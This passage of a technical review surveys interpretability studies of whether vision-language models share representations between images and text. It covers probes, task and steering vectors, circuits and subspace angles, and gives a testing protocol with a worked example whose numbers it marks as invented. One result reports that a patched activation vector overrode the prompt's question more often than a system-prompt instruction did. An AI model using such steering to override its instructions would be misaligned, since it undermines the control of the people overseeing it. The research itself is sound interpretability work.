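Their account of text is less reliable. Replacing the activations at image tokens with the SAE's reconstructions slightly lowered accuracy on three visual question-answering tests, but replacing them at all tokens lowered it almost to chance. The researchers attribute this to the difference between these multiple-choice questions and the captions in the training data. Each token also activated only about five features on average, and an SAE with so few active features can easily split shared concepts by modality, as in Case A.

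But the share of multimodal neurons also rose with depth. The SAE has no influence on the model's neurons, so the trend is probably not just a product of how the SAE divides up activations.

It is unclear how steep the trend is, because the sample was small, apparently 25 SAE features per layer. If 40% of a layer's features were multimodal, a random sample of 25 would typically give a figure between about 20% and 60%. The raters also had to describe each feature in words, and a feature that responds to, say, curved edges in images and a related group of words in text could easily get two descriptions that don't match.

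The text vectors are another source of doubt. Averaging over many images of a class cancels out most of what is peculiar to any one image, but the activation for a class name reflects the name's spelling, position and lack of context as well as its meaning. The rows of the unembedding matrix have the same weakness in early layers as the logit lens. The second method used text activations from the same layer as the image tokens, so the layer mismatch that Krojer and colleagues found may have affected it. A text vector from layer 12 might have worked if added to image tokens at layer 4.

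So "quite disjoint" reasonably describes what these tests found in the early layers of one 7-billion-parameter model, but the evidence doesn't support extending it to VLMs in general, or even to every text-derived direction in LLaVA-NeXT.

### Task vectors that carry over from text to images

When a language model reads a few examples such as "Greece : Athens" and "Italy : Rome", it infers that it should name capitals. Earlier work on text found that much of this inference can be contained in a single activation at the delimiter, the marker between a query and its answer. This activation is called the *task vector*. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether a task vector from text also works when the query is an image.

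In one experiment, researchers gave a VLM five text examples of a task and saved the activation at the delimiter in one middle layer. They then ran the model on an image query without examples or instructions, and replaced the activation at its delimiter with the saved one. There were six tasks, such as naming a country's currency or an animal's Latin species name. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent. Guessing the most common answer among the examples would give 14%.

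| Model | Image query alone | Text examples in the prompt | Text task vector patched in | Image examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0 | 18 | 32 | not tested |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0 | 9 | 31 | 18 |
| Idefics2 | 1 | 18 | 51 | 43 |

A single task vector from text worked better than putting all the text examples in the prompt, which often led the models to just describe the image. Task vectors also carried over from the text-only language model to the VLM built from it, so training on images had evidently left them largely intact. Idefics2 reached 52% with task vectors from its parent model, Mistral, and LLaVA-1.5 reached 37% with those from Vicuna.

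A patched instruction can also override one in the prompt. When the prompt asked one question about an image and the patched vector came from a different question, Idefics2 followed the patched question 36% of the time. When the second question was put in the system prompt instead, the model followed it only 9% of the time.

These results don't contradict those for LLaVA-NeXT, because the delimiter is a text token in both runs and the patched vector encodes the task rather than the picture's content. At the same layer, Luo and colleagues found that the image and text tokens of the examples separated by modality on a t-SNE map, while the task vectors mostly grouped by task. A t-SNE map is limited evidence, but the patching results independently show that task vectors from text work for images.

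They also imply that image content is in a form the text instruction can act on at some point before the answer. To name a capital, later layers have to combine the instruction with a country that appears only in the image. The country could be in that form at the image tokens or at a text token to which the model has already copied the image's content.

### Improving visual answers with text vectors

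Gan, Fu and colleagues made steering vectors from text-only language models and added them to VLMs built on those models (*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025). Their most successful method was the *mean shift*. For spatial relations, they took sentences with words such as "left" or "above", averaged the activations at those words, and subtracted the average for the other words in the same sentences. They chose the layer and steering strength using 500–600 questions and tested on 150 others.

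The table gives the accuracy for mean-shift vectors, in per cent, depending on which tokens received the vector.

| Model | Relations, unsteered | Relations, text tokens | Relations, image tokens | Counting, unsteered | Counting, text tokens | Counting, image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
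| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

With 150 questions, one answer changes the score by 0.7 points. The differences for counting could therefore all be due to chance, and so could the loss from steering PaliGemma2-10B at its image tokens. The gains of 6 to 11 answers for spatial relations at text tokens are more convincing because they occur in all three models.

The researchers also tested mean-shift vectors on five other datasets without retuning the layer or strength. The vectors raised accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.0 for better prompts. The largest gain was in counting simple shapes, where Idefics3's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. A general vector for counting can't contain the number of objects in a particular picture, so the model must have had most of that information already, and the vector helped it use or report it.

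This makes the vectors similar to Luo and colleagues' task vectors. They emphasise a kind of question and supply no visual content. They also aren't very specific, since the vector for object attributes improved answers about spatial relations too. Random vectors would be a useful baseline, but the main comparison is with prompts.

A smaller experiment by Gan and colleagues does test visual content at image tokens. They showed PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a "red" direction at its image tokens in layer 20. The direction came from an SAE trained on the text-only model Gemma-2-9B. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely answer became "orange" and then, above a strength of 75, "red". This result conflicts more directly with the failure of text vectors in LLaVA-NeXT, because a text-derived direction changed the colour the model reported.

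### Why some text vectors work and others fail

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Position | Layer | What the text vector stands for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajaram and colleagues | Image tokens | Several | An object class | No better than random |
| Gan and colleagues, colours | Image tokens | 20 of 42 | A colour | Changes the reported colour |
| Gan and colleagues, relations | Text tokens | Chosen by search | A kind of question | 4 to 7 points more accurate |
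| Luo and colleagues | Delimiter, a text token | Middle | A task | Up to 51% accurate, from 1% |

Token position explains much of the pattern. Vectors from text work most reliably at text tokens, where the model's layers have always processed text. Steering there can succeed even if image tokens represent content in an entirely different way, because the model only has to transfer the image's content to the text tokens in a usable form.

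It can't explain the colour experiment, which used image tokens. The type of concept may matter there. A language model has a handful of common colour words, and Wu and colleagues could already read some colours at LLaVA's image tokens with the logit lens. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them breeds and species whose names take several word pieces. How the vector is built could matter just as much. An SAE direction for "red" is a feature that recurs across a large amount of text, while the difference between two class names comes from a few word pieces.

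The models also handle attention differently. In PaliGemma2, image tokens and the prompt can attend to each other, whereas in LLaVA each token attends only to earlier ones, so image tokens can't use information from a question that follows them. By layer 20 in PaliGemma2, the image tokens may already contain information from the question about colour, which could make them more like text.

The colour result may also come from later layers responding to a direction that images don't use. Adding "red" from text could work like inserting the word "red" among the image tokens. The intermediate rise of "orange" suggests that the vector blended with the colour in the picture, but only weakly, because the picture was already yellow-orange. Testing the same colour vectors in LLaVA-NeXT, alongside image-derived and random vectors, would show whether the concept or the model explains the different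 results.

### Circuits for the same task in two modalities

Nikankin and colleagues compared the components that Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B use for the same task in images and in text, rather than testing chosen vectors. The five tasks were counting objects, doing sums, identifying an object by its position in a scene, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene.

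They first estimated how much each attention head and neuron contributed to an answer. For this they paired each prompt with one that had a different answer, and approximated what would happen if a component's activation came from the second prompt. They then kept only the most important components as the *circuit* and replaced the activations of all the others with those from the second prompt. The *faithfulness* of the circuit is

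F = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none),

where D is the score (logit) of the right answer minus that of the second prompt's answer. D_full comes from the intact model and D_none from a run in which every component has been replaced. If D is 4 for the intact model, −4 with everything replaced and 2.6 with the circuit, then F = 6.6/8, or about 0.83. For each task and modality, the researchers used the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness above 0.8.

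On average, these circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images. Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit by token position and measured the overlap between modalities as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. They rescaled this ratio so that 0 is the overlap of random circuits and 1 is a perfect match.

| Position | Average overlap | Effect of swapping that part of the circuit |
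|---|---|---|
| Data (the image, or the text that replaces it) | Close to 0 | Large loss of faithfulness |
| Query (the question) | 12% | Little loss |
| Last token, which produces the answer | 38% | Little loss |

The low overlap at the question is surprising because the question's words are almost the same in both versions. But overlap can also be low because the circuits differ in size. If one circuit lies entirely within another twice its size, their overlap is only 50%.

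The swap at the data positions is more informative, but it exchanges lists of components, not activations. The model processes the image with only the components that matter most for the text version left intact. A large loss of performance means those components can't do the task on an image. They may handle steps that only text needs, such as joining word pieces into words, while a vision encoder has already recognised the object. The text and image components could still write their results along the same directions.

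Nikankin and colleagues also compared the activations at image tokens with those for the matching text. The two became similar only towards the later layers, too late to influence the tokens that follow much. To test this explanation, they used *back-patching*. They ran the model on an image, saved the activations at the image tokens in a later layer, then ran the model again with those activations inserted in an earlier layer. The remaining layers could then work with the more text-like versions. This closed a third of the accuracy gap between images and text on average, without any training.

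The gain fits the idea that image representations become text-like too late. But back-patching also sends the image tokens through some layers twice, and the extra computation might help regardless of how text-like they are. If so, back-patching text tokens should raise accuracy on the text version by a similar amount. Back-patching also closes only a third of the gap on average, so this delay can't be the whole cause unless the procedure only partly corrects it.

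### Do image representations stay the same across layers?

Back-patching should have little effect if image tokens hardly change between layers. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, argue that this is true of PaliGemma-3B, whose language model has 18 layers. They asked the model to count the objects in each of 100–200 pictures. In each run they saved the activations from layers 2–4 and wrote them over those in layers 15–17, once at the 1,024 image tokens and once at the text tokens.

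They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the patch changed the model's word probabilities. The average was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens. If the model is normally certain of one word, a divergence of 0.20 means that the word's probability falls to about 82%, and a divergence of 34 means that it falls to about one in a quadrillion. In PaliGemma2-10B the figures were 0.28 for image tokens and 40.89 for text tokens, and in Qwen2-VL-2B they were 0.01 and 11.36.

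Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image representations undergo little or no transformation, while text needs processing in every layer. But they would get the same numbers if late layers no longer used the image tokens. The model takes its prediction from the last text token. A change to the image tokens in layer 15 can reach that token only through attention in layers 16 and 17, and a change in layer 17, the last layer, can't reach it. The patch may therefore have had little effect because so few layers remained to pass the change on.

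The text patch included the token from which the model predicts the next word. Replacing that token's final activation with a layer-4 activation makes the model predict from an incomplete computation, which would ruin the prediction however the other text tokens behaved. The difference between 0.20 and 34.23 is therefore mostly between changing positions that the output hardly depends on and changing the output position itself.

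Other results in the study also fit the "unread" explanation. Patching early image activations into the middle layers, where more of the network can still respond, raised the divergence to 0.89. In PaliGemma2-10B, moving text activations from layers 18–22 into the final layers lowered the right answer's logit by only 0.21, compared with 16.70 for activations from layers 2–6, so text tokens don't need every layer either. Rajaram and colleagues found that deleting late image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT hardly affected coherence, which also fits the "unread" explanation.

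In PaliGemma-3B, the last token's attention to image tokens peaked at layer 16. The average per image token was still far below the average per text token, but with over a thousand image tokens the total may be substantial. If layer 16 does read the image tokens, the small divergence is some evidence that early image activations can stand in for late ones. Patching in image tokens from a different photograph would test whether the late layers read these positions at all. A large divergence would mean that they do and can use the early activations, while a small one would mean that they ignore them.

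The direct evidence for stability is also weaker than it looks. Image tokens had a high cosine similarity from each layer to the next, falling to about 0.91 late in the network, but small changes add up over many layers. If each of ten layers turned a vector in a new direction, with a cosine of 0.95 between the vector before and after the layer, the first and last versions would have a cosine of only 0.60. The study also found that the amount each layer adds to the residual stream grew sharply in the last three layers, for image tokens as well as text tokens.

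In another experiment, Shanbhag and colleagues took eight words from each caption, found the image token most similar to each word, and replaced it with the word's vector at the input. Attention to those positions increased. They argue that text vectors enter with less meaning and need more processing, so the model attends to them more. But the replacement also changes the vector's length and removes the offset between image and text tokens, and either change alone could increase attention.

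### Why the accuracy gap doesn't reveal the code

Back-patching connects a change in representations to a change in accuracy. An accuracy gap alone is much harder to interpret, even when it is large. *TokenSwap*, the test that replaces words with pictures, measured this gap for 42 models on 1,516 multiple-choice questions with about 4.6 pictures each. Every model was less accurate with pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points. The average loss was 10.1 points for models trained to reason at length before answering and 25.5 points for the others.

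Two controls narrow down the cause of the accuracy loss. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by at most 1 point in the nine models tested, so longer input isn't responsible. Replacing each word with a picture of the written word lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 7.0 points in seven of the nine models, a small part of the total loss. These models can evidently take a concept from image tokens and use it in a text question. Most of their difficulty is in recognising what a natural picture is meant to show.

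That difficulty can arise even with a shared code. A model might represent "gas tank" along one direction in both modalities, but mistake the picture for a fuel can and so answer a different question. Unclear pictures can also lower accuracy. Two people who chose the intended concept from four options were right for 92% and 89% of the pictures. If about 9% of pictures are misleading, independently of each other, then about 35% of questions with 4.6 pictures contain at least one misleading picture, though many of these mistakes wouldn't change the answer.

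On a matched set of 376 questions, models were 4.6 points more accurate with generated pictures than with photographs retrieved from a large collection. The photographs often contained distracting details. The models' codes were the same in both cases.

If the accuracy gap reflected a general property of a model's representations, the same models should also have large gaps on different benchmarks. *TokenSwap* compared its results with those of SEAM, the test by Tang and colleagues that includes chess positions. Across eight models, accuracy with images correlated at 0.91 between the two benchmarks, but the gaps correlated at −0.03. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but there is no sign of a single trait behind both gaps.

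Training can reduce the gap without settling whether images and text share a subspace. Qwen2-VL-7B had a gap of 16.7 points after training on about 117,000 sample instructions in which pictures replaced some of the words, compared with 26.8 points for a model trained on the same instructions as plain text. The training may have moved image content onto the directions that text uses, or it may have improved picture recognition without changing the directions. Testing a text-trained probe on both models' image tokens could distinguish these explanations, because only the first change would make the probe transfer better relative to one trained on images.

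## How to test a given model, step by step

You can run this protocol on an open adapter VLM such as LLaVA, whose activations you can read and change. It tests one set of concepts at a time, because a model may have a shared image-text representation for colours but not for dog breeds. The example here is animals versus vehicles.

### Choosing the stimuli

Take 20 kinds of animal and 20 kinds of vehicle, with 50 photographs of each. Every item appears in three forms:

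- the photograph, for instance of a dog on a lawn
- a typed caption, "On the lawn stands a brown dog"
- an image of that caption in print.

The printed caption has the same words as the typed caption, but it passes through the vision encoder and reaches the language model as image tokens. If a text-trained probe works on printed captions but fails on photographs, the model either recognises the pictured objects poorly or represents seen objects differently from those named in text. Arriving as image tokens doesn't explain the failure, because printed captions arrive that way too. Printed captions can't replace the photographs, though. Tang and colleagues excluded printed text from their benchmark because it mainly tests whether a model recognises symbols.

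*Reading Between the Layers* has two useful controls for printed words. One compares a photograph of a horse with the printed words "horse" and "house", to check that a match depends on meaning rather than spelling. The other replaces each word with a blank rectangle of the same size. If a probe does as well on the rectangles as on the words, it has learned word length. The fonts should vary too.

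Captions need to match the photographs in detail, including the background, and animals and vehicles should appear against the same range of backgrounds. *TokenSwap* used two filters worth copying. It kept a question only if a model answered correctly with the key concepts present and wrongly with them deleted. It then replaced each image with a written description and kept the question only if the model still answered correctly. It excluded the filtering model from the later comparison, which is a sensible precaution here too.

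The same question should follow every input, and it should not name either category. "What is the main thing here?" would work. In models such as PaliGemma, where image tokens can attend to the question, the image-token activations should come from a run without the question.

Published studies use different numbers of items. *Reading Between the Layers* used 50 photographs for each of 143 classes in one dataset, Hua and colleagues sampled 200 image–caption pairs per dataset for their modality probe, and Tang and colleagues wrote 200 questions per task. With 200 independent test items, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a result of 55% could be chance. With 2,000 items, the margin is about 2 points. But 50 photographs of dogs aren't 50 independent tests of "animal", because a probe that gets one dog wrong will probably get others wrong. The margin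 should therefore be calculated by resampling whole concepts rather than single photographs, which usually makes it wider.

The probes also need enough training data. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, a 2025 study of text models, retrained its probes on 10% to 80% of the data with three random seeds. If transfer is still rising at 80% in a similar check, it may be low only because the probe needs more examples.

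### Four confounds to remove

**Image tokens outnumber text tokens.** *When Vision Becomes Text* (Ou, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.5 an image takes up 576 tokens, while the text has about 30. A modality probe that always predicts "image" would be right for 95% of these tokens. Sampling one image token and one text token per item, as Hua and colleagues did, removes this imbalance.

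**Averaging mixes positions.** The average over an image blends dog patches with grass patches, and the average over a caption blends "dog" with "the". Averaging 576 image tokens also cancels more of the variation than averaging 30 text tokens. If tokens varied independently, the image averages would have less than a quarter of the spread of the text averages. It is better to use a patch from the middle of the object and the last token of the concept word. The concept word should end the caption, because in most language models a token's representation doesn't include information from later words. A second analysis with averages is still worthwhile, since a single patch may miss the content.

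Image tokens usually come first in a prompt, so a caption's tokens can absorb content from a photograph in the same prompt. Ou and colleagues measured the share of the squared length of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens that lay in the subspace of the accompanying text tokens. On one benchmark, it rose from 0.8% in the first layer to 20.9% in the last, compared with about 0.7% for a random subspace. They attribute the rise to text tokens taking up image content, so it isn't evidence that a caption on its own would use the same directions. They also subtracted the text mean from both modalities, which leaves the offset between the two means in the image tokens. If that offset shrinks across layers, it could account for some of the rise.

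The photograph and the caption therefore need separate runs, each in the same place before the question. The question will still start hundreds of positions later after a photograph than after a caption. Repeating the caption runs with neutral filler before the caption shows whether position affects the results.

**Image activations are often longer than text activations.** *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that image tokens had much larger norms (vector lengths) than text tokens. Dot products and differences between means then reflect length as well as direction. Dividing each modality's vectors by that modality's average length puts both on the same scale without changing any vector's direction. Only saved copies of the activations should be rescaled. When the same study shrank image tokens to a hundredth of their length inside the model, the early layers transformed them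 much more, but visual understanding got worse.

The markers that open and close an image also need to be left out. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) reports that in Qwen2-VL, these markers' vectors in the lookup table have norms of about 2.3 to 2.5, while the largest norm for an ordinary word piece is about 1.0.

### The order of tests

Before any of this, the model should be able to answer the question from all three forms of the stimuli. Then come five steps, at every layer or every fourth one:

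1. **Gap and modality probe.** Compute the difference of means, and train a linear classifier to tell image tokens from text tokens.
2. **Centring.** Subtract each modality's mean, computed on training items with the same concepts in the same proportions.
3. **Transfer.** Train a probe for animals versus vehicles on each modality and test it on both, before and after centring, always on kinds of animal and vehicle that it has never seen. Printed captions add a third row and column to the two-by-two table.
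4. **Subspace angles.** Compare the directions along which the concepts vary in the two modalities.
5. **Steering.** Add text-derived vectors to image tokens and see whether the answer changes.

The tests that take the least work come first because their results help interpret the more demanding ones. A failed transfer is hard to interpret until centring has removed the offset, and so is successful steering until transfer has shown that photographs vary along the text direction.

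Researchers should also test text probes from each layer on image tokens from every layer, because the best match may be between different layers, as Krojer and colleagues found. With eight layers, this takes only 64 tests per direction.

If transfer still fails, images and text may share an arrangement of concepts that differs only by a rotation. You can test this by fitting a rotation from centred image vectors to centred text vectors on matching pairs, then repeating the transfer test. The pairs should show things other than animals and vehicles, such as people, plants, food and furniture. A rotation fitted on animals and vehicles could connect two unrelated directions, which is possible whenever both modalities have a readable direction for the distinction. Success on concepts outside the fitting set is good evidence of a common arrangement. Failure is weaker evidence against one, because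 the fit may have used too few pairs, or too few relevant to the concept.

For steering, the first thing to check is whether later layers still use the image tokens. Replacing them with tokens from a different photograph should change the answer. If it doesn't, no vector will work at that layer. Each photograph then gets three kinds of vector: one made from text, one made from other photographs, and several random vectors for comparison. All of them should have the same length relative to the image token, because a vector at the scale of text activations may be too short to have any effect. With "effect" meaning the change in the target answer's score relative to the original answer's,

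relative effect = (text effect − random effect) / (image effect − random effect).

This score is 0 if text vectors do no better than random ones and 1 if they do as well as image vectors. Rajaram and colleagues used 50 random pairs of classes, which is a reasonable minimum when the effect varies from pair to pair. The model's answers also have to stay fluent.

### What angle would chance give?

In thousands of dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular, so an angle of 70 degrees can be a sign of substantial overlap. For two random subspaces with k dimensions each in a space of d dimensions, the average squared cosine of the principal angles is k/d, as *Keep It CALM* (2026) notes. The largest cosine is much higher. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) derives how the angles are distributed when k and d are large, and in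 that limit the largest cosine is

2√[(k/d)(1 − k/d)].

With d = 4,096, the smallest angle between two random k-dimensional subspaces is about 81 degrees for k = 30 and 59 degrees for k = 300. Simulating these angles is easier than deriving them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) compared its angles with those of 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces, which takes very little computing time. A low percentile of the simulated angles is a better cut-off than their average. *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) uses a low percentile, and warns that similar subspaces can still have angles that look large.

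The study of multiple-choice questions shows why the baseline matters. It found average angles of 65 to 70 degrees between the subspace that predicts a model's answer and the one that directly sets the scores of the answer symbols, and called the two "clearly separated". But random subspaces of three or four dimensions in models of this size would be more than 88 degrees apart on average, so these two are different but clearly related.

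Every comparison has to use the same number of dimensions. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* keeps as many directions as it takes to explain, for example, 99% of the variance, and counts those with a cosine very close to 1 as shared. Chance rarely produces such a cosine unless the subspaces fill about half the space, but estimation error can easily push a shared direction's cosine below the cut-off.

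Random subspaces are still too easy a baseline for adapter VLMs. In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) replaced every image token with random numbers of the same overall length before it entered the language model. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 percentage points in all 13 models, but the median of the largest cosine between the image and text subspaces was higher with noise (0.83) than with real images (0.71). CKA and two other common measures didn't reliably distinguish noise from images either.

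The layers that both modalities pass through are the main cause. Each layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix that favours a few output directions whatever the input. Image and text tokens therefore share those directions even if the image tokens contain no meaningful content. In deep layers, the largest cosine approached 1 with noise as well as with images.

Wang and colleagues propose measuring the difference between the largest and second-largest cosines. Noise shares mostly one direction with text, while real images share several, so the difference is bigger for noise (a median of 0.32, against 0.13 for images). This difference separated noise from real images in all 13 models. Photographs unrelated to the question fell in between, at 0.21, although they lowered accuracy slightly more than noise did. The measure detects structured image content, but it doesn't show that "dog"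 has the same direction in both modalities, because the several shared directions could encode something else.

For a question about concepts, it is better to average the activations for each concept and compare the subspaces that these averages span. Three baselines then help:

- The same calculation with shuffled concept labels gives the overlap that comes from the network's favoured directions.
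- A run with noise in place of the image tokens gives a second estimate of it.
- Two halves of the photographs, compared with each other, give the best result that the amount of data allows.

### Where a t-SNE plot belongs

A t-SNE plot can help find faults in the data before the first test and illustrate a result after the last one. *Reading Between the Layers* uses one in its opening figure to illustrate how photographs and printed words move together across CLIP's layers, but its evidence comes from transfer and retrieval tests.

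A published plot should come with the layer, token positions, number of points, perplexity and any centring or rescaling. It should also come with the repeats, centred version and silhouette scores described earlier, and the transfer table should appear next to it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the tests give these results at layer 16 of a model with 4,096 dimensions:

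| Test | Invented result | Invented comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Modality probe | 100% | 50% by chance |
| Image-trained probe on captions, before centring | 55%, AUC 0.95 | 94% for a text-trained probe |
| Image-trained probe on captions, after centring | 88%, AUC 0.95 | 94% for a text-trained probe |
| Cosine between the image and text directions for animal versus vehicle | 0.75 | 0.10 with shuffled labels, 0.95 between halves of the photographs |
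| Text-derived steering at image tokens | 60% of the image-derived effect | 0% for random vectors |

The modality probe shows that a flat boundary separates the two sets of vectors, and they would probably form two clusters on a t-SNE map. We can't yet conclude anything about the animal direction from either fact.

An AUC of 0.95 means that a random animal caption scores higher than a random vehicle caption 95% of the time, so the probe's direction separates the two groups well. Accuracy is only 55% because the threshold is wrong for captions, which makes the probe give nearly every caption the same label. Without the AUC, the 55% could be mistaken for evidence of separate codes.

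Centring corrects the threshold and raises accuracy to 88%, compared with 94% for a text-trained probe on the same captions. *Reading Between the Layers* rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. On that scale the two results are 0.76 and 0.88, so the direction learned from photographs achieves about 86% of the text-trained probe's score on the captions.

The cosine of 0.75 (about 41 degrees) is consistent with this small loss. If noise were equal in all directions, a probe 41 degrees off the best one would lower accuracy from 94% to about 88%. The shuffled-label result of 0.10 rules out the network's dominant directions as the main reason for the overlap.

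Finally, the steering result shows that later layers respond to the text direction at image tokens. If they responded only to the part of the text vector that lies along the image direction, we would expect an effect of about 75%. The measured effect is 60%, perhaps lower because the best text vector comes from a different layer.

The most reasonable conclusion is that, at layer 16, the model represents animals and vehicles in a code largely shared between images and text, with an offset between them. The two directions are about 40 degrees apart, so some directions may be specific to images or text. The main conclusion would be weaker if text-to-image transfer were near chance or the shuffled-label cosine were close to 0.75.

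### What each pattern of results allows

Real results will often fall between the rows of this table, and different layers of the same model may belong in different rows.

| Conclusion | Pattern of results | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared code with an offset | The modality probe succeeds. After centring, transfer in both directions comes close to same-modality accuracy. Concept directions are much closer than with shuffled labels, and text steering clearly beats random vectors. | Transfer fails on new concepts or new caption wordings, or a learned rotation improves it greatly. |
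| Alignable code | Both same-modality probes succeed, but transfer stays near chance after centring. A rotation fitted on other concepts restores it. | A rotation fitted on mismatched pairs works equally well, or text probes from another layer transfer without any rotation. |
| Separate codes | Both same-modality probes succeed, but transfer fails between all pairs of layers, with and without a rotation. Image vectors steer the model and text vectors do no better than random ones. | Transfer succeeds between any two layers, or the rotation starts to work with more pairs. |
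| Shared only in late layers | Text probes from every layer fail on early image tokens, while transfer on late ones comes close to same-modality accuracy. | Early image tokens match text from middle layers, or the late overlap is equally large with noise tokens or shuffled labels. |
| Undecided | A same-modality probe is weak, the margins include both chance and full transfer, or transfer and steering disagree. | More concepts, other token positions or a layer where the model still uses the image tokens give one of the patterns above. |
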